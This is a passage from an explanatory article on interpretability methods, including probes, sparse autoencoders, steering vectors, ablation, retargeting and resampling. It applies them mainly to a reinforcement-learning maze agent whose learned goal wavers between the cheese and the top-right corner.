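The result was weaker when measured over all free squares in 30 mazes. The swap changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the other maze had its cheese at a random spot and 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For eleven other channels picked at random, the averages were 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. So the cheese's position mattered only for the chosen channels, but less than the team had expected. They suspect these channels have a large effect on the mouse's actions in general.

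The count of eleven includes only the channels that people could identify by eye. Visual inspection will miss a feature that the network spreads over many channels, and the team probably did miss some, since real cheese attracts the agent more strongly than edits to these eleven channels do. They did not find a matching set of channels for the other candidate goal, the top-right corner.

### Why a channel works as a map

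Looking for activations that follow the cheese makes sense because of how convolution works. In one dimension, a filter with weights w computes each output from a few neighboring inputs:

$$y_i = \sum_k w_k\, x_{i+k}$$

Each filter uses the same weights at every position, so if the cheese moves three positions to the right in the input, the filter's response to it also moves three positions to the right. Until the final layers, which combine the whole grid, each layer spreads information only to nearby positions. Cheese in the top-left corner of the image can therefore affect only part of the grid halfway through the network.

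The alignment is approximate. Pooling steps, which keep only the largest number in each small neighborhood, shrink the image to a 16 by 16 grid, while the maze has 25 by 25 squares. Mini and colleagues convert between the two by simple scaling. If we count columns from zero, the center of column i lies

$$\left(i + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\cdot\frac{25}{16}$$

squares from the left edge of the game grid. For column 10 this is 16.4, which falls in the seventeenth square, but the cell also covers part of the sixteenth and a sliver of the eighteenth. No cell matches exactly one square, so an experimenter can aim an edit at a neighborhood of the maze but not at a single square.

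A grid position shows where a channel responds, but the experimenter still has to work out what it responds to. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found many channels in a Sokoban agent that directly represent its tendency to move in a given direction, either soon or later on. *Localizing goal misgeneralization* found channels in the maze network's last convolutional layer that have high values only around the mouse. Each channel's total corresponds to a direction, such as up or right.

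### Probes

Browsing works when a channel shows the feature plainly. A linear probe can pick up a feature that is spread over many activations. It predicts a label, such as whether there is cheese in the maze, from recorded activations h:

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(p \cdot h + b))}$$

Training sets the probe's weights p and its offset b, and leaves the network as it was. (Attribution, which estimates how much each activation contributed to an output, is another search tool, and researchers have used it on CoinRun.)

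*Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a 2024 study, probed the maze network for the presence of cheese. Its data covered all positions of the mouse and the cheese in an empty 15 by 15 maze, and half of the examples had no cheese. The probes were perfectly accurate at most layers, but this is not very informative on its own, since the cheese is plainly visible in the image. Limiting each probe to the activations most correlated with cheese was more informative. An accurate probe needed more than 100 activations at the first internal layer the study probed, more than 50 at the next, and only one at the layer where Mini and colleagues found their eleven channels.

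Yet distant cheese had almost no effect on the mouse's choices. The network still represented the cheese's location when it made little use of that information, and the study acknowledges that its results are correlational. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) shows a sharper gap between predicting behavior and influencing it. It compared two probes that predicted behavioral traits about equally well, with R² values of 0.795 and 0.792. (R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.) Pushing the model's activations along the first probe's direction had no effect on its behavior, while pushing them along the second's changed the intended trait. So probes can help identify activations to edit, but editing them is necessary to test whether they affect behavior.

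A probe can also succeed because it has learned to compute the feature itself. Small probes and comparison probes guard against this. In the Sokoban work described earlier, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, the smallest probes had 160 parameters and used only the activations at one square to predict how the agent would later move onto that square or push a box off it. The researchers trained matching probes on the raw observation to see how much a probe could predict without the agent's activations. Another control is to train the probe on an untrained network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses probes that recover the board position from a network trained on the game Othello. The same kind of probe fails on a copy with random weights, so the success comes from what the network learned.

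A linear probe can also miss a feature that the network stores nonlinearly. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) looked for the ball's position in networks trained to simulate Breakout. In one layer, a linear probe had an R² of −0.27, worse than guessing the average, but a small nonlinear network reached 0.91 on the same activations. With raw pixels as input, R² was −1.31.

Whether one searches activations from before or after the model reasons can also matter. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through text mazes toward a goal square. Their probes recovered a rough map of the agent's and the goal's positions, which the model encodes nonlinearly. The activations held more of this map before the model reasoned about its move, and more about the next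 action afterwards. Someone looking for the goal's position would therefore do better to search the earlier activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs a label, so it can only find features that the experimenter has thought of. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero at any one time. *SAEPO* (2026) gives the standard form. For activations x, the features f and the reconstruction x̂ are

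$$f = \sigma(W_{\rm enc}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\rm dec} f + b$$

where the W matrices and b are learned, and σ is a function that sets many of the values to zero. Training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. S is commonly the sum of the features' absolute values, so the second term penalizes using many features at once. λ sets the balance between the two terms. This is meant to make each feature stand for one thing, such as "cheese here".

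When an agent's activations form a grid, the experimenter would like to keep track of which position each activation comes from. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) does this for a robot policy by encoding each position separately with one shared set of features, so a feature's meaning includes where it is active. Applying this method to the maze network would turn the 128 activations at each grid cell into a longer list of feature activations for that cell.

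Sparse autoencoders have given mixed results so far. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained an autoencoder on an agent that plays a rule-learning game, and compared its features with human-defined concepts, such as which shape the agent had selected. It added a training term that requires the features to predict the agent's actions, so that the autoencoder keeps the information that matters for behavior. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) found that autoencoders separated the features of an Othello network more cleanly than linear probes did. However, *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at detecting a known property. These findings are compatible, since separating features is a different task from detecting a property someone has already named. *How does an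 agent with multiple goals choose a target?* found no features specific to one object in an agent trained to collect several objects in turn.

An autoencoder's features are unlabeled, so a researcher has to infer what each one represents from when it is active. The researcher then has to edit the feature to test whether the agent uses it.

### When the search finds a mixture

All these methods depend on the data, and the training levels are poor data for this problem. Suppose a layer has just two activations, the coin's position and the position of the end of the level. In training the two are always equal, so the network only produces pairs like (10, 10) and (6, 6).

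A contrast pair made from those two levels gives the difference (4, 4), so ranking the activations can't distinguish the coin from the end. A probe for the coin's position with weights α and β is exactly right on every training level as long as α + β = 1. Common training methods favor small weights, so they will produce (0.5, 0.5). That probe will also be perfect on new levels of the same kind. But on a level with the coin at 2 and the end at 10, it outputs 6, halfway between them.

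A sparse autoencoder's penalty is lower when it merges the coin and the end of the level into one feature. Suppose each feature's decoder vector has length 1 and the penalty is the sum of the feature activations. Reconstructing (10, 10) with separate features for the coin and the end gives a penalty of 10 + 10 = 20, while a single feature along the diagonal gives about 14.1. On every training level, the merged feature reconstructs the activations just as well with a lower penalty.

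Editing along such a mixture affects the coin-seeker and the end-seeker in the same way, so the test can't distinguish them. In the toy example, if the experimenter lowers the probe's output from 10 to 2 along its own weights, both activations become 2. Both agents, standing at x = 5, then score −3 and turn around. A network that doesn't represent the coin and stores the end's position in both activations would also appear to have a coin representation, because the probe would be right on every training level.

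The remedy is to search on levels where the features don't always change together. The levels (10, 10) and (2, 10) differ by (8, 0), which isolates the coin's activation. A probe that is right on both levels must satisfy 10α + 10β = 10 and 2α + 10β = 2, so α is 1 and β is 0. In the network with no coin representation, both levels produce the same activations, so no probe can fit both, which is the correct result. Mini and colleagues' pair of mazes also separated the features, because the cheese changed while the corner stayed in place.

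The experimenter should then test the chosen activations on levels that were not used to select them, because with 32,768 activations, some will look convincing by chance. If each activation rose or fell at random, about 128 would rise in all eight contrast pairs.

This only separates features that the experimenter thought to vary. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) trained a probe to predict when a web-browsing agent would refer to a page element that does not exist. Pushing the agent's activations along the probe's direction suggested that the direction also encoded the format in which the agent writes its actions.

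In the maze network, a high total in channel 73 of the last convolutional layer is better labeled "the mouse will go right" than "the cheese is to the right". The two labels coincide in training, where the mouse nearly always heads for the cheese, so telling them apart requires mazes with the cheese outside its training area. *Localizing goal misgeneralization* compared both kinds of maze at decision squares where the channel's total was high. With the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 area, as in training, the path to the cheese led right in 98% of cases. With the cheese elsewhere, it led right in only 33%, but the mouse's most likely move was to the right in 98% of cases in both sets. The drop from 98% to 33% may be somewhat inflated, because decision squares in the training-like mazes are closer to the cheese on average, and the post did not correct for that.

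## Removing or strengthening a feature

The contrast pair that led to the eleven cheese channels also lets an experimenter take the cheese out of the computation without choosing any channels. Mini and colleagues used the difference between its two sets of activations as a steering vector, the cheese vector. Write Activ(m, c, x) for the activations halfway through the network when the maze is m, the cheese is at c and the mouse is at x. The cheese vector is then

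$$V_{\rm cheese} = {\rm Activ}(m, c, x_{\rm start}) - {\rm Activ}(m, \varnothing, x_{\rm start})$$

where x_start is the mouse's starting square and ∅ means no cheese. At every later step in the maze, the experimenter replaces the activations with

$${\rm Activ}'(m, c, x) = {\rm Activ}(m, c, x) + \alpha\, V_{\rm cheese}$$

and the remaining layers run as usual. Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector and setting it to +1 adds it. The team tried to tune α, but it made no appreciable difference.

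### Subtracting the cheese

On the starting square, the subtraction can't teach us anything. The terms cancel, and the later layers receive exactly what they would have received from a maze without cheese. Once the mouse has moved to another square x, the edited activations are

$${\rm Activ}(m, c, x) - {\rm Activ}(m, c, x_{\rm start}) + {\rm Activ}(m, \varnothing, x_{\rm start})$$

and these equal the no-cheese activations at x only if the cheese changes the activations by the same amount wherever the mouse is. Suppose a layer has two activations, which are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it when the mouse is at the start. The cheese vector is (1, 1). If the activations at another square are (0, 0) with cheese, the edit turns them into (−1, −1). Hiding the cheese there might also give (−1, −1), or it might give something else.

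Subtracting the cheese's effect is more likely to match hiding the cheese here than in an arbitrary network, because convolution ties each activation at this depth to a limited patch of the image. If the patch contains the cheese but never the mouse, the cheese changes that activation by the same amount at every step. So when the mouse is far from the cheese both at the start and at the current step, the subtraction is the same as hiding the cheese. The edit is a real test only when some patches contain both the mouse and the cheese.

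Mini and colleagues measured the effect at the decision squares of 100 mazes. The median probability of the action leading to the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of heading for the top right rose substantially, and the probability of doing anything else barely changed. The action leading to the cheese became noticeably more likely in only one maze, where its probability rose by 0.005.

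A large enough disturbance might make the mouse less likely to reach the cheese just by damaging the network. To check this, the team added a vector of random numbers about the same size as the entries of the cheese vector. The mouse then no longer navigated coherently. With the cheese vector subtracted, it still navigated well, so general damage didn't explain its loss of interest in cheese. The random vector is a fairly weak control, though, because it doesn't resemble any difference the network normally produces.

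Subtracting a cheese vector computed in a different maze is a stricter control. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the maze 0 cheese vector in maze 3, it had no effect, although it was a natural difference of the right kind and size. It did work in maze 795, which has different walls but cheese in the same place. They found that a cheese vector often transferred to mazes where the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, horizontally and vertically.

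This ruled out their first idea, that the vector carried a general motivation to seek cheese, since such a motivation should work in any maze. Grietzer proposed instead that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one place in the image. This would explain why the edited mouse often behaves like a mouse in a maze without cheese, as it did in maze 12. Maze 7, one of the exceptions, is only 5 by 5 squares, so the mouse is always close to the cheese and many activations depend on both. That may be why the edited mouse behaved differently there from a mouse in the same maze without cheese, but one small maze is weak evidence for this explanation.

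The method also worked on other agents in the series. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, had predicted with 80% confidence that it would visibly work on at least 7 of the 14. When he tried it, it worked on all those that ever went out of their way for cheese, though the agent trained on the 2 by 2 region did so too rarely for a clear verdict.

### Strengthening the pull of the corner

The other candidate goal is harder to turn into a contrast pair, because every maze has a top-right corner. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when the highest square it could reach there was closer to the actual corner of the grid. Hence the altered maze described earlier, m⁺, whose open path reaches the extreme corner. Turner left the mouse and the cheese where they were and subtracted:

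$$V_{\rm top\text{-}right} = {\rm Activ}(m^{+}, c, x_{\rm start}) - {\rm Activ}(m, c, x_{\rm start})$$

The paper's main text prints the two mazes in the opposite order and leaves the cheese out of one, but its appendix and Turner's post both subtract the original maze from the altered one. The path matters because, in Turner's experience, an isolated empty square in the corner doesn't produce a working vector.

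In maze 0, the unedited mouse tends to end up in a dead end well below the top-right corner. Adding the top-right vector at half strength had a minor effect, and adding it at full strength drew the mouse strongly to the corner. Five or ten times full strength had little further effect. At twenty times, the mouse became more likely to move down or left, and the policy broke down. The vector usually had less effect in small mazes, and it had none in one of the smallest.

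Over the same 100 mazes, adding the vector made the mouse more likely to choose the path to the top right at the decision square. The vector also transferred between mazes better than the cheese vector did, but its effect sometimes changed. The vector from maze 0 sent the mouse to the corner in maze 2, while in maze 28 its effect looked more like a push up and then right. A vector from a very small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a much larger one.

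The two edits also work together. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They were surprised that two changes to the same activations did not interfere. But both edits push the mouse the same way, so this is an easy case. A harder case would be to add the cheese vector and subtract the top-right vector, and neither of those edits worked.

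### When one direction shows nothing

Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it less likely to head for the top right. An experimenter who tried only these two edits might have concluded that the network used neither feature, although subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector had strong effects.

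A limit on how much a feature can influence the policy would explain why subtracting the cheese vector changes the agent's behavior but adding it does little. Suppose the cheese's pull on the agent is min(f, 1), where f is the strength of the cheese signal, and visible cheese already gives f = 1. Subtracting the vector lowers f to 0 and removes the pull. Adding it raises f to 2, but the pull stays at 1. This matches Grietzer's blinding hypothesis, since a stronger signal has little effect on a network that already detects the cheese.

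The top-right vector would need a floor instead. Suppose the pull toward the top right is max(f, 0), and f is 0 in an ordinary maze. Adding the vector then raises the pull to 1, and subtracting it changes nothing. Such floors are common in these networks, which repeatedly set negative numbers to zero. Turner doesn't claim to know the cause. Not every agent has the ceiling, either, since adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in maze 0 for the agent trained on the 6 by 6 region.

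Adding the cheese vector in a maze that already has cheese is also not the reverse of subtracting it. Subtracting it moves the activations toward those of the same maze without cheese. The reverse would be to add it in a maze without cheese, which at the starting square would exactly reproduce the activations of the maze with cheese. Adding it where there is already cheese produces activations that may not occur in any real maze.

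*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a paper on locating circuits in language models, describes the general problem in terms of logic gates. Suppose two components both carry the cheese's position and the mouse can find the cheese using either one. These components form an OR gate. Removing one changes nothing, but restoring one when both are missing brings the behavior back. In an AND gate, the network needs both components, so removing either one changes the behavior, but restoring only one when both are missing has no effect. An experimenter therefore needs to test both removing and restoring a feature before concluding that it is unused.

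### Setting a channel to zero

Ablation is a blunter way to remove a feature. Grietzer's zeroing of channel 55 weakened cheese-seeking only slightly, while subtracting the whole cheese vector, which covers all 128 channels, nearly abolished it at decision squares. Resampling also suggests that channel 55 does only part of the work. Replacing it with its activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere changed the action probabilities by 0.31% on average, compared with 0.18% when the cheese was in the same place. Swapping all eleven cheese channels, with the cheese elsewhere, had about four times the effect. (Channel 52, picked at random for comparison, gave 0.06% in both cases.)

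As in the toy model, zero isn't a neutral value here. Channel 55 is usually about 0.6 at the cheese and about −0.2 elsewhere, so zero lies between "cheese" and "no cheese". Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a scale for this. For an activation that takes the value a in the original situation and a′ in a contrasting one, setting it to v is a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

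A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the contrasting value. For channel 55 at the cheese, m is 0.2 and Δ is −0.8, so setting the channel to zero is a dose of −0.5, or three quarters of the way to "no cheese". Everywhere else, the same edit moves the channel a quarter of the way toward "cheese". This second change probably matters less, because the next block of the network begins by discarding negative values. However, negative values can also bypass that block.

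At the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector applies a dose of −1 to every activation that the cheese affects, and adding it applies a dose of +3. Ahmad and colleagues worked with language models that judge statements true or false, and found that the effects of an edit grew almost in proportion to the dose between +1 and −1, then leveled off below −1. They did not test doses above +1, but +3 is far outside the range of natural values, so there is little reason to expect a proportional response there.

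Replacing a feature's activation with its average isn't necessarily better than setting it to zero. In image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting channels to their average did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. When an ablation has little effect, the experimenter should report the replacement value and how far it is from the value the network would compute if the feature were absent.

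### Backups that hide a removal

A network may also compensate for an ablation, and the clearest evidence of this comes from language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. They measured how much each layer contributed directly to the score of the model's preferred answer, then ablated the layer by replacing its output with its outputs on other prompts. Ablating a layer should lower the score by at least the layer's direct contribution, since later layers may depend on it too. For most layers and most prompts, the score fell by less. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20, which offset part of the drop.

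The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have made the model robust to missing parts. The compensation was incomplete, so ablating a layer still lowered the score on average, but the drop understated the layer's importance.

In GPT-2-small, a small language model, some components can mask the effect of removing others. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that copy information between words, contribute much of this prediction. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three lowers the model's margin in favor of the right name by only 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. This small drop understates the heads' importance because eight other heads act as backups.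 Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate ablations added together.

An ablation of a single component can't always find such a backup. Suppose the cheese's pull is max(a, b), where a and b are two copies of the cheese signal, both equal to 1. Removing a leaves the pull at 1, and so does removing b. Each copy looks exactly like a component that has nothing to do with cheese. Gong and colleagues therefore measure a component's effect twice, once in the intact network and once after removing a chosen set S, and score it by the growth:

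$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with } S$$

When S contains only a, removing b now lowers the pull from 1 to 0, so b scores 1, while an irrelevant component still scores 0. On GPT-2-small, this score ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact network alone. Removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, lowered the figure to 40%, worse than chance. The backups therefore belong to this particular circuit and don't respond to damage in general.

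Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups lie idle until something breaks. In their account, many of these components push against the main signal all along, and removing the signal only releases them. They fit the contribution of a component r as

$$E_r(\lambda) = {\rm own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where λ is the dose given to the main signal. A negative γ means that r opposes the signal less as the signal weakens, and may end up supporting the answer. Of 81 components they examined in four language models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They also fit this line to seven heads in the GPT-2-small circuit, and all seven opposed the main signal. The disagreement matters in practice. A component that already pushes the other way has a measurable effect before any ablation, so an experimenter could find it in advance, while a perfectly dormant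 copy can only show up after the main one is gone. On either account, a weak ablation is poor evidence that a feature is unimportant.

Compensation can be spread across many neurons, so there may be no compact backup to remove. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found cases where the 1,000 neurons that changed most in a model's final layer accounted for only about half of the change there. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for telling living things from nonliving ones, then repeated the search on what remained. It found no strong, compact replacement, although it couldn't rule out a diffuse one.

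For agents trained by reinforcement learning, the evidence is more indirect. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) ablated the final convolutional layer of a maze-solving agent, and the agent still solved mazes but took more steps. In one control task, *How Do You Act?* (2020) ablated up to a third of an agent's units with only a marginal loss of performance. These results don't establish that other parts of the network took over, because the ablated parts may have been spare capacity.

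In the maze network, the other ten cheese channels are the most obvious candidates to compensate for the loss of channel 55. They are at the same depth, so removing channel 55 can't change their activations, but later layers may need only some of the eleven. A co-ablation test would set channel 55 to zero and measure how much this increases the effect of ablating each of the others. A channel whose effect grows would be compensating for channel 55. If no channel's effect grows, the slight effect of the original ablation more likely means that channel 55 contributes little to the behavior.

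### What is left after the removal

The behavior that remains after removing a feature is evidence about the other candidate goals. Subtracting the cheese vector left the mouse still able to navigate and very likely to go toward the top right. If it had sought only cheese, it should have had no particular preference, like the toy coin-seeker with the coin's term set to zero. So the network has some tendency toward the top right that doesn't depend on registering the cheese.

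The unedited mouse also often heads for the top right when distant cheese is in plain view. This is evidence that the tendency is more than a fallback brought out by the edit, which was a possibility because the network never trained on mazes without cheese.

The removal doesn't show what is pulling the mouse there. In maze 0 it settles well short of the corner. Mini and colleagues at first dismissed such mazes as exceptions to a simple mix of cheese and corner, and they now say that was wrong. A habit of moving up and right could produce much the same path as a goal of reaching the corner. Evidence from the opposite edit is also incomplete, because subtracting the top-right vector did not remove the pull toward the corner. The closest result to removing it is in *Localizing goal misgeneralization*, where modifying one late channel raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found cheese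 in the bottom right corner from 40% to 52%.

Removing a feature completely also gives little information about how strongly the agent was drawn to what it represents. Suppose the cheese pulls the mouse with strength 3 and the top right corner with strength 1. Removing a fraction k of the cheese's pull changes the mouse's choice when 3(1 − k) falls below 1, so k must exceed two thirds. If the cheese's strength were 1.2, k would only have to exceed one sixth. Full removal changes the choice in both cases, so an experimenter who wants to compare the two pulls has to lower the feature in steps and record where the choice changes.

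## Moving a feature to another place

Moving a feature is a more specific test than removing it, because the experimenter can predict where the agent will go. If the mouse uses channel 55 to find the cheese, it should walk to wherever the experimenter moves the channel's peak. Random damage to the network could easily stop the mouse from reaching the cheese, but it is unlikely to send the mouse to one chosen square.

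### Editing one activation

Mini and colleagues chose a square of the maze, found the cell of the 16 by 16 grid that covers it, set channel 55's activation in that cell to +5.5, and let the remaining layers run as usual. This edit, which they call retargeting, changes one activation out of 32,768.

Reversing the earlier scaling gives the cell. Since 25 columns of squares map to 16 columns of cells, some neighboring squares get the same edit. For example, the first two columns of squares both fall in the first column of cells.

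The mouse often walked to the chosen region and ignored the real cheese, but the edit did not work for every square. In maze 0, edits worked reliably in the upper half and less reliably in the lower half. Other mazes seemed to follow the same pattern. When asked about the largest mazes, the team estimated off the cuff that editing roughly eleven activations had a 50% success rate for the top left and about 14% for the bottom right.

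The same kind of edit had a very similar effect in channel 88, but in channel 42 it worked only in certain parts of the maze. Both channels visibly follow the cheese, so later layers can use two channels differently even when their activations look alike.

The +5.5 edit leaves the original peak at the real cheese, so channel 55 then has two peaks. The team also tried setting the whole channel to about −0.2, its usual value away from the cheese, except for one positive cell. The mouse followed the new peak about as well as before but was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the edit had erased the peak there.

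### Normalized path probability

To measure retargeting over whole mazes, Mini and colleagues asked how likely the mouse is to walk straight to a given square. There is only one shortest path to each square, so they could multiply the probabilities of the steps along it. But that product shrinks as the path gets longer. A mouse that takes each correct step with probability 0.9 walks a 4-step path without error 66% of the time and a 20-step path only 12% of the time, although it is equally reliable at every step. They therefore took the geometric mean, which they call the normalized path probability:

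$$P_{\rm path}(s_t \mid \pi) = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here s₀ is the starting square, s_t is the target, t is the number of steps between them, and π(a_i | s_i) is the probability that the policy takes the correct step from square s_i. If the four steps to a square have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, their product is about 0.36, and its fourth root is about 0.78.

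On a 10-step path, a score of 0.63 means that the mouse walks straight to the target only about 1% of the time, although the number may look like better than even odds. The score also doesn't show where the mouse goes wrong. It is 0.63 if the mouse takes each of the ten steps with probability 0.63, but also if it takes nine steps with probability 0.99 and one turn with probability 0.01.

On 13 by 13 mazes, the average score over all free squares was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they instead set one cell in each of the eleven cheese channels to +1.0. The team calls this a slight improvement, but for a square 10 steps away, the same increase would double the chance of a direct walk, from 1.3% to 2.6%. The team removed the cheese from the mazes for these measurements to reduce variance, so the edit had to compete with the mouse's tendency to go to the top right,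 but not with real cheese.

Retargeting worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the top-right path, which runs from the mouse's starting square to the top-right corner. With the seven most effective channels edited, the score fell from about 0.9 for squares on that path to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off it. The unedited mouse also rarely visits distant squares, so the team divided each score by the score without the edit. That ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edit helped even where it seldom succeeded. The decline with distance is partly an effect of maze size, because the longest distances occur only in large mazes.

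The fairest way to judge the edits is to compare them with real cheese on the target square, because the mouse often ignores real cheese too. If the mouse ignores an edit in the bottom right, this counts against the channel only if real cheese on the same square would have attracted it. Real cheese drew the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did.

### Where the rest of the cheese signal is

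The gap between real cheese and the edits probably means that the network has cheese-seeking mechanisms beyond the eleven channels, but it may also be partly due to how crude the edits were. Each edit changed only one cell per channel, while cheese in the middle of the image can affect up to 100 of the 256 cells in a channel at this depth.

The network has no memory, and its later layers receive all their information about the image through this layer's 32,768 activations. Any other information they use to locate the cheese must therefore be in the other 117 channels, in a form that people did not recognize by eye. This fits the much stronger effect of subtracting the whole cheese vector.

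Mini and colleagues describe the cheese representation as redundant, which could mean either that any one channel is enough or that each channel contributes part of the pull. If any one channel were enough, the network would behave like the earlier example in which the pull is max(a, b), where raising b to match a adds nothing. But the team reports that in the maze network, small edits to eleven channels worked better than a large edit to one, which suggests that the channels' contributions add up, at least in part.

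There is also some evidence from a different maze agent, built from layers that are easier to analyze. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, researchers trained probes to detect cheese at one particular position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. At the output of every residual block, the probes had F1 scores above 99.8%. (An F1 score combines missed detections and false alarms, and 100% is perfect.)

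A residual block adds the result of its own computation to its input. When the researchers probed only the convolution inside each block, the scores ranged from 0% to 69%. The cheese signal therefore seems to pass through most blocks largely unchanged, without being recomputed in each one. Finding it at six depths would then mean finding the same signal six times, which is a weaker kind of redundancy than eleven channels in the same layer carrying it.

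### Borrowing activations from another maze

An experimenter who edits activations by hand has to guess what the network's own signal looks like. Resampling avoids the guess by copying the chosen activations from a run on a different maze. Mini and colleagues used it to test the hypothesis that the eleven channels affect the mouse's behavior only by representing the cheese's position on the screen.

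The logic comes from causal scrubbing, a method Lawrence Chan and others proposed in 2022. If part of a network matters only because of certain features of the input, then randomizing everything else should not change what the network does. Activations copied from a maze with cheese in the same place should therefore not change the mouse's behavior, even if all the walls are different. Activations copied from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved there.

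In the team's examples, the second prediction holds when the other maze has its cheese near the top right, and the mouse goes there. When that cheese is in the bottom right, the mouse usually ignores it and goes to the top right.

At decision squares, the most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place and in 11% when the place was the same. The 40% could not have been 100%, because the cheese's old and new positions often call for the same first step and the mouse sometimes ignores the cheese anyway. Mini and colleagues don't report how often moving the real cheese to the new position changes the most likely action, which would be a useful comparison. The 40% also counts any change of action, even one that doesn't lead toward the new position.

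The average over all free squares in 30 mazes fits the hypothesis less well. Copying the cheese channels with the cheese in the same place should have changed nothing, but it changed the action probabilities by 0.88%. That is more than the 0.60% for randomly chosen channels and not far below the 1.26% for cheese at a random place.

The measure may be part of the problem, because it averages the change in probabilities over every square. In a maze with 100 free squares, an edit could reverse the mouse's choice at the one decision square, from 90% for the cheese and 10% for the corner to 10% and 90%. The probabilities there change by 80 percentage points, but the average over the maze is 0.8 points. An edit that shifts the probabilities by 0.8 points on every square has the same average, although it would hardly affect where the mouse ends up. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that their average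 doesn't distinguish these cases.

One commenter suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse would be there in the long run. This would stop unvisited squares from diluting the result, but if the mouse walks to the corner and stays there, the decision square would get almost no weight. Weighting by expected visits within one episode seems better. Counting the decision squares where the mouse's more likely move changes also avoids the dilution, though it treats a shift from 51% to 49% the same as a complete reversal. I would rely more on this count here, since the candidate goals disagree at decision squares.

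### Values the network never produces

Channel 55 is usually about 0.6 at the cheese, so +5.5 is about nine times its natural peak. On the dose scale that Ahmad and colleagues proposed, where −1 is a full switch from "no cheese" to "cheese", writing +5.5 into an empty cell is a dose of about −13. The +1.0 used in the eleven-channel edit is a dose of −2 for channel 55. Mini and colleagues tried a range of sizes and tuned the +5.5 by hand on maze 0 to strengthen the retargeting rather than to keep the value realistic.

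An activation set above its normal range can steer an agent through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Suppose channel 55's activation is a, and its only effect is through a later unit that computes max(0, a − 2) and pushes the mouse toward the corresponding part of the maze. In an unedited network a never exceeds about 0.6, so this unit always outputs 0. Changing a to 5.5 makes the unit output 3.5, and the mouse goes to the location the experimenter chose. The experimenter would conclude that the agent uses the channel to choose its destination, even though the unedited agent would behave the same if the channel were always zero.

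This can't be the whole explanation in the maze network, because setting channel 55 to zero weakens cheese-seeking slightly, and natural values copied from other mazes change the mouse's choices. But zeroing the channel has a much smaller effect than the +5.5 edit, so the edit probably exaggerates how much the mouse normally relies on that channel. Repeating the experiment with +0.6 and a realistic pattern around the peak would be a simple check.

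Size is not the only danger. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example in which a modest edit has the same problem. Their small network has four activations, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)$$

$$u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

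The network assigns an input to class A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive. Class A inputs produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 and 0.5. Class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which both score 0. The third unit is 0 for all four.

Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Its score is 0.5, so the edit has turned B into A. But u₁ and u₂ are both 0, and the whole score comes from u₃, which no natural input activates. The same edit on the other class B input works through u₁, which the network does use. The outputs alone don't show that the edit worked differently in the two cases.

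Grant and colleagues also show that an edit like this can be harmless in one context and change the behavior in another. So an edit that appears to have no side effects in 30 mazes could still have them in another.

### What resampling does and doesn't prevent

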